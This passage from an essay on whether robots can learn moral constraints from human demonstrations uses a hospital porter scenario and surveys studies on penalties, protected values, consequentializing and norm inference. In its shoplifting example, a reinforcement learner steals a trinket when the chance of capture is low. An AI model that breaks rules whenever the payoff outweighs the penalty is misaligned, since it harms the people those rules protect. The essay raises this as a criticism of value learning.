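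One reason to prefer the deliberation model to simple averaging is the compromise effect, people's tendency to choose a middling option over options that are excellent in one respect and poor in another. Suppose three moves have probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 when only the task counts, and 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 when the penalties count too. Any weighted average of the two sets gives the middle move 1/3 and at least one other move 1/3 or more, so averaging can never make the middle move the clear favorite. The deliberation model can, and on 100 random grids it also took shorter paths and broke fewer constraints than averaging did.

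The demonstrations came from computed policies rather than from people, and Glazier and colleagues left experiments with human decision makers for later work. The trade-offs are human-like in that the model reproduces known quirks of human choice, but this does not show that people treat moral rules the same way. A porter torn between his lunch and a patient's privacy may well attend to each in turn. That would describe how he came to breach the patient's privacy, and he could still have been wrong to do so.

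### A budget for breaches

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, learn a limit on an average, such as at most three units of energy per trip, instead of a penalty. They argue that hard constraints are a poor fit for unpredictable environments because nobody can reduce the chance of a violation to zero.

Their program finds the policy that earns the most reward within the budget under the current costs. It then changes the costs to make the policies it has found as costly as possible, while keeping the average cost of the demonstrators' trips within the budget, and repeats both steps. In an idealized version, the last policy produces the same trips as the demonstrator, provided that only one policy earns the demonstrator's reward. In two small grid worlds and two pole-balancing tasks, the practical version recovered the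 true constraint more accurately than the method in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Anwar and colleagues, 2021). Its average squared errors were 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for the 2021 method.

On the ward, matching the porters means entering an occupied room about once in a thousand trips, so the porters' lapse becomes something the learner is allowed to do. When demonstrators do worse than they could have, Gaurav and colleagues expect their method to find other constraints under which the demonstrations are optimal. A person learning a job from flawed colleagues, however, would want to keep open the possibility that the colleagues were at fault.

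### Whether a price can act as a threshold

A penalty of 25 points resembles a threshold rule, because a robot that has it stays out of the room for any gain below 25 points and goes in for any gain above. But near the threshold, the two differ in how strongly they favor one choice over the other. When the gain is 24 points, the penalty makes entering worse by a single point, and in the maximum entropy model a porter would enter 27% of the time. At 26 points, he would enter 73% of the time. A simple threshold rule forbids him to enter at 24 points and no longer restricts him at 26, so the probability of entering jumps from zero to nearly one.

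Demonstrations could therefore give some evidence of a threshold, though they cannot for an absolute rule. If ten porters each faced a gain of 24 points and all took the corridor, their trips would favor a threshold at 25 over a penalty of 25 by about 23 to 1. The hospital would also need trips with gains above 25, because a penalty of 30 points would explain the ten detours too but would make entries at 26 points rare. Even then, porters who weigh a penalty very precisely would produce almost the same jump in entries as a threshold. The result depends on how error-prone the designers assume porters are, and few wards would have enough trips with gains this close to the threshold.

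With a fixed penalty, small benefits can also add up until they outweigh it. Suppose the robot is carrying sheets for thirty patients, and the designers count each patient's wait separately. A 40-second shortcut is then worth 120 points, more than the penalty of 25. Someone with a threshold rule might reply that delivering sheets slightly earlier is not an emergency, however many patients benefit.

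A penalty and a rule that lapses once the stakes are high enough can also lead to different choices beyond the threshold. Suppose the robot carrying the blood can take a route through one occupied room, which gains 40 points over the corridor, or a faster route through two, which gains 45. A penalty of 25 points per room leaves the first route 15 points ahead of the corridor and the second 5 points behind it, so the robot takes the first and disturbs one patient. If the rule lapses instead, only the ordinary inconvenience to the second patient counts against the faster route, and the five points gained by reaching the dying woman sooner may well outweigh it.

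Designers can build in the jump by setting a large penalty below some level of stakes and a small one above it. The jump is difficult to learn, because these programs attach penalties to single steps, such as being in an occupied room, whereas the stakes depend on how one whole route compares with another. The designers would have to supply the stakes as a feature of the situation. If they supply "emergency" as a yes-or-no feature, the program learns a rule with an exception, much as Portmore writes the exception into the description of the forbidden act.

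### Values that people call untradeable

Some people say that no benefit would justify a certain act. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that such attitudes come from rules about actions, and that people care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results. In one of their questions, which Lim and Baron quote, a company that does something objectionable has one share left on special offer. Another buyer will take the share if you don't, and your purchase will not affect the price. People who still think buying it is wrong are treating the rule as a limit on what they themselves may do, which is close to a side constraint.

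Lim and Baron asked 58 students in Malaysia, 90 in Singapore and 66 in the United States about twenty issues. In all three countries, the values that students refused to trade had the properties that Baron and Spranca had proposed. The students thought small violations were as bad as large ones, felt obliged to follow the value, became angry when others violated it, and tended to deny that anyone needed to make the trade-off.

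People who say a rule is absolute sometimes change their minds when asked to think of exceptions. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) read 50 students a list of thirteen acts, such as electing a politician who had made racist comments or felling an old-growth forest. In 57% of their answers, the students said that no benefit could make the act acceptable. When asked to imagine such a benefit, they could do so for about half of those answers, but they withdrew only about a tenth of them. In a later experiment, some people had to look for counterexamples on half of the issues. The share of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on those issues and stayed at about 46% on the rest.

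Refusals weakened further when the harm was only a risk. Forty-nine people judged a new strain of wheat that might kill a few of those who ate it or wipe out a wild species. Some had said they would accept the wheat only if it did no harm, or would reject it even then. When the benefit was certain, these people still approved it in 43% of cases if the chance of harm was one in ten million, and in 7.5% if it was one in ten. This is weak evidence against an absolute rule, because anyone with such a rule must decide what to do about tiny risks, and Baron and Leshner suggest that some people round one in ten million down to zero.

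Their last experiment also varied the number of violations, from one to 125. Approval fell as the number rose, by about as much for protected values as for others, although someone who thinks one violation is as bad as many should not care about the number. Only 29 people had values of both kinds, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between them.

Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". That describes what people, mostly students and paid internet volunteers, say when questioned about policies few of them would ever decide. The paper also separates values from conduct. People who find that they have violated a value may regret the act and keep the value, and their guilt is a sign that the value is real. A porter could sincerely say that no shortcut justifies using a sick person's room, take one on the way to lunch, and feel bad about it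 all afternoon. The penalty learner would still set the penalty for breaking his rule at only a few dozen seconds of walking more than the shortcut saved him.

Later studies disagree about what protected values are. *Protected values and omission bias* (1999) links them to a greater reluctance to cause harm by acting than by failing to act, as one would expect if they were prohibitions. It also reports that some people will sacrifice a protected value more readily to prevent a loss than to make a gain. An ordinary penalty cannot reproduce this difference, because a reward function counts avoiding a one-point loss the same as gaining one point.

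*Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* found the opposite in environmental scenarios. People with protected values preferred to act, and their values were associated with duties to act more often than with prohibitions. If a value mainly requires people to save forests, it is a goal they refuse to trade off, which Nozick distinguishes from a side constraint. The claim that people with protected values are insensitive to quantity is also unsettled. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* measured preferences in two ways and reproduced the insensitivity with only one of them.

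### When people accept a breach

*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) comes closer to the porter's case because its participants judged particular breaches of an everyday rule. Awad, Levine and colleagues recruited 407 people online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each read about a line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport and said whether it would be all right for someone to go straight to the front. The 25 reasons for doing so included needing to replace a dropped soup spoon, urgently needing sugar because of diabetes, and just wanting a sandwich.

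These three cases fit the explanations of the porter's trip fairly well. The man with the soup has already waited his turn, so his case looks like an exception. The diabetic's need is great enough to override the rule. The third person is pushing in. In each case, a camera above the counter would record someone walking to the front.

If people had followed the bare rule against cutting in, they would have rejected every reason. If they had used a rule with one exception, for anyone who does not want the main thing the line is for, the answers would have split into two groups. Instead, the share who approved varied gradually from reason to reason. Awad and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge each case by something more complex than a simple rule. But each person answered only yes or no, so the gradual average could also come from a hundred people who each have a slightly different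 sharp rule, just as fifty porters with different rules can produce a price that none of them has.

The participants also rated how each breach would affect the people in line, the person cutting in, and everyone involved if all those in the same situation did the same. The last rating correlated most strongly with their verdicts. Awad and colleagues connect it with contractualism, the family of moral theories that look for rules everyone could agree to. Levine and colleagues (2024) describe a related process, in which people imagine what the affected parties would agree to if they could negotiate, and judge the breach by that outcome. In the published version of the queue study, Awad and colleagues (2024) built these considerations into a model that predicted people's verdicts better than standard machine-learning methods. The model learned from judgments about breaches, which a month of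 routes doesn't include.

A program can compute part of this. *When it's not out of line to get out of line* uses a simulated world in which characters line up for water, and estimates how acceptable it is to leave the line by working out what would happen if every character headed straight for the water. A hospital could run the same test on its porters. The patient might have forty visitors a day if everyone carrying linen cut through the room, but only one a year if the only porters who did so were carrying blood for a dying patient. The hungry porter fails the test if his situation is described as "wants to get somewhere sooner", because that is true of every porter on the ward. He might pass if the designers describe it as "has missed breakfast and is five minutes from the end of a double shift", so they also have to decide which descriptions to allow.

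## Keeping a rule for a reason and avoiding a cost

The records don't include the hungry porter's reason for going in or the other porters' reasons for staying out. The drip stand, the wiping, or respect for the patient could each explain the 999 detours, but only respect for the patient would make the porters' rule a moral constraint.

This suggests an argument that does not depend on how much was at stake. Whether someone is keeping a moral constraint depends partly on their reasons. People with different reasons can do the same thing in every recorded situation, so the record can't show that they are keeping a moral constraint. Even if the hospital knew exactly how strict the porters' rule was, a porter who would not enter for any gain might be refusing out of respect for the patient or out of terror of infection.

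### Habits, rules and excluded reasons

H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) gives the classic account of what such records leave out. A group has a habit if its members mostly behave alike. Most of them may go to the cinema on Saturday nights, for example, but nobody is at fault for staying home. A group has a rule if its members also treat the behavior as a standard. They criticize people who depart from it and regard the departure as a good reason for the criticism. Hart imagined an outsider who watches a traffic light until he can predict that cars will stop when it turns red. The outsider treats the red light as a sign that cars will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain, while the drivers treat it as a signal to stop.

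The robot that records the porters is in the outsider's position. It would have better evidence of a rule if it also recorded what the charge nurse said to the hungry porter. But it still might not learn the reason for the rule, since nurses also criticize porters who forget to wipe down a trolley.

Joseph Raz described one way in which a rule can differ from a heavy cost. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) he introduced exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, a woman named Ann has to accept or refuse an investment by midnight, after a long and stressful day. She refuses without working out whether the investment is good, because she is too tired to trust her judgment. Her tiredness gives her a reason not to act on her own view of the investment's merits.

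A porter can treat the ward's rule in this way. When the shorter route goes through the patient's room, he does not weigh the 40 seconds he would save against her peace, because the rule excludes saving time as a reason to go in. Getting sheets to thirty patients slightly sooner does not change this, since the rule excludes that reason for each of them. But an exclusionary reason excludes only some considerations, and a rule that excludes convenience need not exclude saving a life, so he may still run through with the blood. A hard constraint is cruder, since it rules out entering the room whatever the reason.

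In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) examines how far an observer could tell such a person from someone with unusual preferences. He begins with a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host put her in the most comfortable chair, but who will not take it herself. Her preferences may cover how she came by a chair as well as how it feels, or she may have imposed a constraint on herself and picked the best of the remaining chairs. Sen shows that an observer can describe the self-imposed constraint with an "as if" preference, which ranks the forbidden options below the rest. He accepts the match as formal theory, but he thinks an explanation of how people behave needs more.

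### Restating a rule as a ranking of outcomes

Philosophers use a more ambitious version of Sen's construction, called consequentializing. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates this with a theory on which acts are right if they accord with God's will, and God wills that people keep the Ten Commandments. A consequentialist can match the theory's verdicts by ranking outcomes in which the agent breaks no commandment above outcomes in which she breaks one. Lying is then wrong on both theories, but for different reasons, since the first appeals to God's prohibition and the second to the lower rank of the outcome.

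In 1993, James Dreier described a general method for building whatever features of an act a theory treats as relevant into the act's consequences. If the theory contains an absolute side constraint against breaking promises, a broken promise gets a negative weight that takes priority over everything else, so other considerations only break ties. In an example from *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, an absolute ban on lying becomes an instruction to each person to assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

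The words "her own" are essential. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his. Two broken promises are worse than one, so a ranking that everybody shares would favor Abe breaking his promise. To match the constraint, Abe needs a ranking of his own, in which breaking one promise himself is worse than two other people breaking theirs. The designers in the faulty-map case gave the delivery robot this kind of ranking when they counted only its own entries.

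Portmore (2007) argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that a ranking of outcomes can reproduce the verdicts of any plausible moral theory. If he is right, the argument from reasons holds even for an observer with unlimited records. Suppose the hospital knew what every porter would judge permissible in every possible situation. Those judgments would fit both a theory of constraints and a ranking in which certain outcomes are terrible for the porter who brings them about.

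*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) gives a formal account of this gap. It represents a moral theory by which properties of an option matter in a given situation and which sets of those properties outweigh which others. Together these determine which options are permissible, but two theories can differ in both respects and still permit exactly the same acts. Dietrich and List compare this with scientific theories that predict the same observations but explain them differently. Dreier thinks that little is at stake in such cases. Dietrich and List reply that anyone who thinks moral reasons matter should disagree, because a theory is also supposed to explain why an act is right.

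Their format also shows how close a constraint can be to a cost. On one theory, the number of rights the agent would violate matters, and an option with fewer violations outweighs one with more. On a stricter theory, the same violations matter, but an option must have none to outweigh anything. The two theories permit the same acts whenever the agent can avoid violating any right. When every option includes a violation, the first theory permits the option with the fewest violations and the second permits nothing.

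Not every rule can be restated this way, however. Dietrich and List borrow a case from Sen in which a polite guest may take any slice of cake except the largest. When there is a large, a medium and a small slice, she may take the medium or the small one, but when the large slice is gone, she may take only the small one. No ranking of slices fits both choices, because the medium and small slices would have to be tied in the first and the small one ranked higher in the second.

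Someone could keep the ranking consistent by describing the option as "a medium slice when it is the largest left". But if a description may include the entire situation, each option occurs only once, and the ranking becomes a list of verdicts on individual cases. Constraint learners have a similar problem when designers don't limit the candidate rules, because the rules that fit best then forbid every step that nobody took.

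Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that a theory's verdicts come from maximizing a single complete ranking of possible worlds exactly when three conditions hold:

1. The verdicts don't depend on who is choosing.
2. Every situation includes at least one permitted option.
3. If one option is right and another wrong in some situation, the wrong one is never right where the right one is also available.

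Side constraints break the first condition. If I must choose between a world where I violate a right and one where you do, I should choose the world where you do, but you should choose the one where I do. Absolute rules break the second if they can conflict, as they did for the robot caught between an occupied room and the operating theater. Theories that require only a good enough result break the third. Suppose an outcome is acceptable if it contains at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. If the available outcomes contain 100, 80 and 120 units of well-being, 100 is acceptable and 80 is not. If the 120 is replaced with 60, 80 becomes acceptable too.

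Giving each person a separate ranking would get around the first condition, but Brown objects that there would then be no single good that everyone ought to maximize. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, disagrees with him and defends a form of consequentialism in which value is the same for everyone but constraints still apply. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* goes further than Brown and argues that the strategy fails for the ethics of Aristotle and Kant.

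Engineers can avoid most of this dispute because they don't need one ranking for everybody and can give each robot its own cost function. Where Brown's limits do apply, the routes people take may not show it. A porter who thinks every option is wrong still takes one, and his route looks like anyone else's, so the evidence that he thought it wrong would be his apology.

Some critics object to restatement even when it gives the right verdict in every case. *Consequentialism, Agent-Relativity, and Moral Side-Constraints* considers a man who refuses to kill one bystander to stop a villain from killing two. Perhaps killing someone himself would be especially bad from his point of view. That might explain his squeamishness, but not why killing the bystander is wrong. The same objection applies to a penalty in a reward function. The robot stays out of the room because entering would lower its score,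 whereas on Nozick's view the patient is the reason to stay out.

### Speed limits, engines and shoplifters

Constraint learning defines constraints without regard to the reasons for them. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never goes above 100 km/h, because that is the speed limit, and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s², because its engine can't. Both limits go into the same set of forbidden state-action pairs.

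One set of forbidden combinations is enough to predict what this car will do on this road, but the difference between the two limits matters once the car or the road changes. Fitting a stronger engine removes the old limit on acceleration but leaves the speed limit in place, while turning onto a road with a higher speed limit does the opposite. The owner can also break the speed limit and deserve a fine, but she can't exceed the engine's limit. A program that has only the set of forbidden combinations can't determine which of them to drop after a change.

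*Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes a simulated shopper who has $50 and finds a trinket that costs $30 but is worth $60 to her. She can buy it, steal it, or leave without it. She loses 100 points if she is caught stealing, and 0.1 points for each moment she spends in the shop. Buying the trinket gains her 30 points. Stealing it gains 60 minus 100 times the chance of being caught, so theft scores higher when that chance is below about 30%. A reinforcement learner will then steal, and a program that learns its reward from that learner's behavior will learn to steal too.

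Honest behavior is also hard to interpret. Suppose the chance of being caught is 50%. Stealing is then worth 10 points and buying 30, so a shopper who thinks theft is wrong and a shopper who fears only the punishment will both pay. If the designers leave the punishment out of the nominal reward, stealing appears to be worth 60, and a constraint learner will infer a ban on theft from either shopper. If they include the punishment, paying is the better option, and the learner will infer no ban from either. The shoppers act differently only when the risk is low enough that stealing is worth more than buying. At a 5% chance of being caught, for example, stealing is worth 55 points, and only the shopper who thinks theft is wrong still pays.

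Arnold and colleagues argue that better examples would not solve the whole problem. In their view, even a program trained on the right behavior in every state would learn what to do but not why.

### From what people do to what they ought to do

The shoplifters illustrate an older problem. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that factual premises alone do not entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), an early version of a 2021 paper by Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson, applies this to machines that learn values from conduct. For example, "Porters go around occupied rooms" does not entail "robots ought to go around occupied rooms". The inference needs a further premise, such as that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values people display.

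Kim, Hooker and Donaldson reject that premise because people often behave badly. Research suggests that most people cheat by a small but significant amount, and *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) adds that machines that imitated this would do harm. If trainers remove the bad examples, the machine's norms come from the trainers' own principles, which Kim, Hooker and Donaldson think the trainers should carefully state and defend. The supervisor who deletes the hungry porter's trip is in this position.

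*The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the objection. A person's choice between options might reflect a deep ethical commitment, a passing whim, conformity, a misunderstanding, or an attempt to influence what the machine does later. Modelers usually assume that some utility function lies behind all of these choices, and the paper treats this assumption as a moral commitment, though it looks technical.

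The objection is logically sound, but a hospital can answer it by adding a modest premise that a new robot ought to follow the practice of experienced porters unless someone has good reason to think the practice mistaken. New employees start work on much the same basis. The premise is defensible, and the robot still needs demonstrations to learn what the practice is. But the premise also depends on people who can recognize a mistake, and they can't get that ability from the records alone.

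### A brain-imaging test

Brain activity might show whether people are following a rule or avoiding a cost, if their conduct does not. Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, tested this with 43 adults, 32 of them in a scanner. The participants read 62 pairs of opposed statements, one statement at a time. Some statements were trivial, such as "You are a Pepsi drinker", and others concerned belief in God or killing an innocent person. The participants then chose one statement from each pair and said whether they would accept money, hypothetically, to disavow it.

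Participants learned only afterwards that they could actually sell their answers. For each answer, they could name a price from $1 to $100 for signing a document that stated the opposite, or refuse to sell. A roll of two dice produced a number up to 100, and the sale went through if that number was higher than the price. Berns and colleagues classed a value as sacred if the participant would not put a price on it. On average, participants put prices on 59% of their answers, with a range from 8% to 100%.

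Six to fourteen months later, 28 of the scanned participants made their choices again and said how they had arrived at each one. They cited right and wrong for 73% of their sacred values and for 28% of the others. The researchers used these answers to find which brain regions were more active when people chose by right and wrong, and which when they chose by costs and benefits. They then looked at the scans taken during the first reading, before anyone had mentioned a sale.

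Berns and colleagues found that the left temporoparietal junction, the one region linked with right and wrong, was more active for sacred values, which people later refused to sell. Two parietal regions linked with costs and benefits were more active for the values people priced. A wider search also showed more activity for sacred values in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which earlier studies had linked with retrieving rules. Berns and colleagues concluded that people process sacred values as rules rather than by calculating utility.

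But the stakes were very low. Each person's payment was an average over all the items, so selling one more answer could add at most $1.61, and signing the document bound nobody to act on it. Berns and colleagues argue that a limit above $100 would have made little difference, because prices became rarer toward the top of the range. But they infer this from choices over small sums, and refusing to sell one's belief in God for a dollar or two is weak evidence that one would refuse a million dollars.

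The brain regions are also uncertain evidence, because each of them does many things and the sacred statements differed from the trivial ones in more than sacredness. The researchers checked several other explanations, including the statements' length and richness of meaning. When they excluded statements about illegal acts, the prefrontal difference remained but was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). A third region linked with costs and benefits, the orbitofrontal cortex, showed no difference.

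Later results only partly agree with those of Berns and colleagues. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* scanned supporters of an Al Qaeda associate while they rated their willingness to fight and die for various values. Sacred values produced less activity in parietal regions, as Berns and colleagues would expect, but also less in the inferior frontal gyrus, which overlaps the prefrontal area where they had found more. The tasks differed, and *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* cautions that findings from people selected for extreme views may not apply to others.

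The questionnaire results are the most relevant to the porters. People gave a basis other than right and wrong for about a quarter of the values they would not sell, and cited right and wrong for about a quarter of the values they would sell. Even when the offers of money were real, refusing to sell did not reliably show why someone held a value.

### The case for conformity

A hospital manager might say that it doesn't matter why a linen-delivery robot stays out of a patient's room. The patient can sleep if it stays out, whether it does so out of respect for her or to avoid lowering its score. The manager might compare the robot to the guard on a circular saw, which we judge by whether it prevents injuries.

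Kant allowed for this in his example of a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price because honesty is good for business. Kant denied that the shopkeeper's conduct had moral worth, but a child buying bread still paid the right amount. The hospital is buying deliveries, so it doesn't need the robot's conduct to have moral worth.

The manager could add that reasons make people less predictable. A porter who understands why the rule exists can persuade himself that this patient won't mind, especially when he is in a hurry, while a robot with a hard constraint has no such motive to make an exception. Arnold and colleagues reject learning from behavior alone, but they count it as an advantage of that approach that it focuses on what a system does rather than on whether it is conscious or a person. If two robots would act alike in every possible situation, Dreier's view that little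 is at stake seems right, at least for the patient.

This is a good reply if the robot behaves as someone with the right reason would in every situation it will actually meet. The porters' records show this only for ordinary deliveries.

### Where the reason changes what to do

The table shows which route would make sense in four situations, depending on the reason for the porters' detours. The last column shows what a robot with a learned ban on occupied rooms would do.

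| Situation | The bed and drip stand block the way | The trolley needs wiping after an occupied room | It is wrong to use a patient's room as a corridor | Robot with the learned ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delivery, patient in bed | Corridor | Corridor | Corridor | Corridor |
| Patient waves the porter through | Corridor | Corridor | Room | Corridor |
| Patient is at X-ray, bed and drip stand remain | Corridor | Room | Room | Room |
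| A narrow robot that fits past the drip stand and has nothing to wipe | Room | Room | Corridor | Corridor |

The argument from reasons is weaker than it seemed, because these three reasons lead to different conduct in some situations. If the records include a few cases where patients let porters through and a few trips made while patients were at X-ray, a program with the right features could tell the reasons apart. Other pairs of reasons are harder to distinguish. A porter who respects patients and a porter who fears complaints act differently only when nobody would complain, for instance when the patient is unconscious and no one is watching. A robot that follows porters around and records them would have trouble observing this, because its presence means the porters are being watched.

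The learned ban also does fairly well. If the porters' reason is moral, the robot goes wrong only when the patient invites it in, and that mistake wastes 40 seconds. But a patient can also withdraw permission. Suppose she has let porters through all week, then asks them to stop this morning. By the afternoon, she and the room look the same as before she asked, so a reward function that depends only on the present state can't reflect her request.

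Arnold and colleagues prove a general version of this point. In their example, the right action in one state alternates between two options, depending on what happened earlier. For any reward function over those states, a policy that always takes the same action in that state can earn the maximum reward, yet it is wrong half of the time. Designers can fix this by storing the patient's latest answer as part of the state, but they have to know already that her permission matters.

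Permission also affects what a porter owes the patient afterwards. If he runs through uninvited with blood for an emergency, he might still apologize later, but if she invited him, he has nothing to apologize for. A program can give both trips the same score because going in was the better option both times.

A person knows what an empty room is, but the records may not make clear to the program what "empty" means. Patients, beds and drip stands usually arrive and leave together, so the program might learn to avoid rooms with beds instead of rooms with patients. It would then stay out while the patient was at X-ray, which does no harm. But it would also drive in if someone had taken her bed away for repair and she was sitting in an armchair.

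The narrow robot, like the car with the new engine, is a new case. No porter could have demonstrated it, because no porter fits past the drip stand. If the porters took the detours because of the drip stand or the wiping, the robot can ignore the constraint. If they took them because of the patient, it has to keep it. Keeping the ban is cautious and, on this ward, probably right, but the designers would be basing that choice on what they know about patients.

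The functional reply can hold in all three cases if the designers add the right features and settle the right questions in advance. The robot then conforms because other people understood the reason for the rule. This works well as long as those people can foresee what will happen on the ward.

A learned constraint works less well when someone asks the robot to explain itself. Suppose the robot drives into a patient's room and her daughter asks why. Its sensors may have missed her mother, the gain may have outweighed the penalty, or it may have mistaken a wave at a fly for an invitation. The daughter needs to know which it was to judge whether it will happen again. Arnold and colleagues point out that someone standing in line can explain it by saying what they have learned standing in line is, that they are waiting for a ticket, or how a line works. A constraint learned from routes supports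 only the first kind of answer, that porters seldom went that way. They therefore propose storing norms as explicit statements that a system can use to justify its actions and that people can correct. Robots that cite rules and language models trained on the reasons for rules are both attempts at this.

The daughter might also tell the robot that her mother has finally fallen asleep. A porter who kept out of the room for her mother's sake would push his trolley more quietly past the door. The robot's constraint covers only the room, so it would go down the corridor at its usual speed.

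## What a rule inferred from examples covers

A constraint learner's only data are the steps that porters took and the ones they could have taken but didn't. To decide cases that no porter met during the month, it has to infer a rule from these data, such as "do not enter without the patient's consent".

### Conduct nobody demonstrated

Most of what a robot could do on a ward never appears in the records. During the month, no porter cut through the kitchen, stopped to let a bed pass or left a trolley across a fire exit. Most constraint learners permit such acts unless a ban would clearly improve their fit to the records, which is why they missed the ban on the operating theater. Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, instead forbid by default whatever nobody did.

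The program goes through the demonstrations one step at a time. The first time a demonstration shows an action in a given state, the program records that action as obligatory there. If a later step shows a different action in the same state, it records both as permitted. Everything else stays forbidden until the program gets evidence or an instruction to the contrary. The robot then learns its task by trial and error, but it chooses only among permitted actions and takes the obligatory action where there is one.

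The main test used a simulated supermarket, where a shopper had to reach the baskets from a random starting point. After 1,000 demonstrations, the program had a single obligatory move for 278 of the 349 squares that were in bounds and not already next to the baskets. The robot broke no rules while learning, since it could try only moves that a rule-abiding shopper had made from the same square. It also reached the baskets nearly every time from the start of training, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 practice runs to do well.

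The supermarket's rules included bans on shoplifting, blocking the exit and bumping into other shoppers, but none required anyone to step north from a particular square. The demonstrator was a program that lost 1 point for every step and 50 for every violation, so most of the "obligatory" moves were presumably just the quickest way to the baskets. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an act their program classes as obligatory may only be the best one available, and that one it classes as forbidden may only be "suboptimal".

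On the ward, this program would learn to stay out of the operating theater, and out of the kitchen too. Its treatment of the patient's room is more worrying, because it assumes that every demonstrator obeys the rules, and it doesn't count how often each action occurs. After 999 detours, the hungry porter's one trip through the occupied room would make both routes permitted. The robot would then go through the room every time, because that route is faster.

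The default also fails when something unexpected happens. If a passing bed pushes the robot onto a square nobody visited, every action there is forbidden, and the robot is as stuck as it was between the occupied room and the theater. The learned moves are tied to one floor plan, so they would be of little use in another store.

Scheutz and Little wrote a second program to infer rules that could apply in new situations. It compares whole shopping trips, finds the places that two shoppers both visited, and records which facts about the shoppers changed between one shared place and the next. From two trips with different shopping lists, it inferred that a shopper must at some point have a basket, have something in it, pay, and be at the exit. A robot could cite such a rule to explain why it stopped at the checkout. But a customer who finds nothing she wants may leave without paying. Since both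 shoppers in the examples bought something, the program couldn't distinguish a duty to pay from a duty to pay for what one takes.

### How people fill the gaps

People face the same problem when they learn a few rules and then meet a case that none of them covers. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, describe two ways to fill the gap: natural liberty, which permits whatever no rule forbids, and residual prohibition, which forbids whatever no rule permits. They found that people who learn prohibitions tend to infer natural liberty, while people who learn permissions tend to infer residual prohibition. The second tendency was less consistent, and in their first two studies, people who had learned permissions gave answers that did not differ from chance.

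Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the experiment with 80 adults and got a clearer result. Participants read about a farm with four barns and a rule book for mice that contained only two rules. Half read that mice may visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and half read that mice must not visit either. All then rated, from 1 to 6, how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn. The average rating was 1.9 among those who had read permissions and 5.7 among those who had read prohibitions.

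Both inferences make sense if the teacher knows the rules and is trying to be helpful. Such a teacher would have mentioned the green barn if it were another exception. Some of Gaus and Nichols's participants gave this reason.

The porters, however, choose their routes to deliver linen, not to teach the robot, so their never entering the kitchen doesn't show that the robot should stay out. If the hospital asked them to show the robot everywhere it may go, they might make a point of walking through the kitchen, and their staying out of the operating theater would then suggest that the robot may not go there. Without such a request, the porters' behavior doesn't support forbidding everything they weren't seen doing, and the designers who forbid it are choosing to do so as a precaution.

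Scheutz and Little's program records one action as obligatory and forbids the rest. Adults don't seem to treat obligations this way either. Stegall and colleagues told another 40 adults that mice must visit the red and yellow barns. These adults generally denied that the green barn was forbidden, rating that idea 2.7 out of 6 on average. Of 33 children aged four to six who heard similar rules, 23 said it was not okay to go into the green barn, which is closer to how the program treats obligations.

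In *Unspoken Rules* (2018), Nichols and Gaus found that people who had learned one permission and one prohibition still tended to assume a new act was allowed, but less so when it might do harm. A hospital could copy this by letting the robot try unfamiliar places except where a mistake would be dangerous. The robot would have to classify an operating theater as dangerous and a kitchen as mostly safe, which it can't learn to do from records in which porters visit neither.

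Gaus and Nichols favor natural liberty for open societies because it lets people try things in circumstances that nobody foresaw. Nozick's side constraints likewise allow whatever they don't forbid. A robot that may do only what porters have done is limited to a list of permissions, which is a different kind of limit from a side constraint even when the list happens to be right.

### Narrow rules and wide ones

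A learner also has to decide how far a rule extends. "Do not enter an occupied room" is a narrow, act-based rule. "See to it that nobody enters an occupied room" is wider, because people can break it by failing to stop someone else from entering. In the case of the faulty map, only the wide rule requires the robot to go to the switch.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, studied how people choose between such readings. According to Judgment Misguided's *Learning social rules* (2016), participants saw examples of violations in which someone's action caused a certain outcome. They extended the rule to similar acts with similar outcomes, but not to cases in which someone merely failed to prevent the outcome.

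Nichols and colleagues explain this by the size principle, which holds that the most probable rule is the one that covers the least while still covering all the examples. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates the principle with dice. A friend picks a die with between six and ten sides, rolls it twelve times, and gets a number below six each time. Each number has a probability of 1/6 on a six-sided die and 1/10 on a ten-sided one, so the twelve rolls favor the six-sided die over the ten-sided one by (10/6)¹², or about 459 to 1. Similarly, if half of the ways to break the wide rule about rooms are failures to stop someone else, five random violations that are all cases of someone entering would favor the narrow rule by 2⁵, or 32 to 1.

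On the same assumption, one example would favor the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. Yet Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that participants in the 2016 study inferred the narrow rule from a single example. They suggest that people expect a new rule to be act-based because most of the rules they already know are. In one of their experiments, people who had first learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to read the next rule as forbidding people to allow an outcome.

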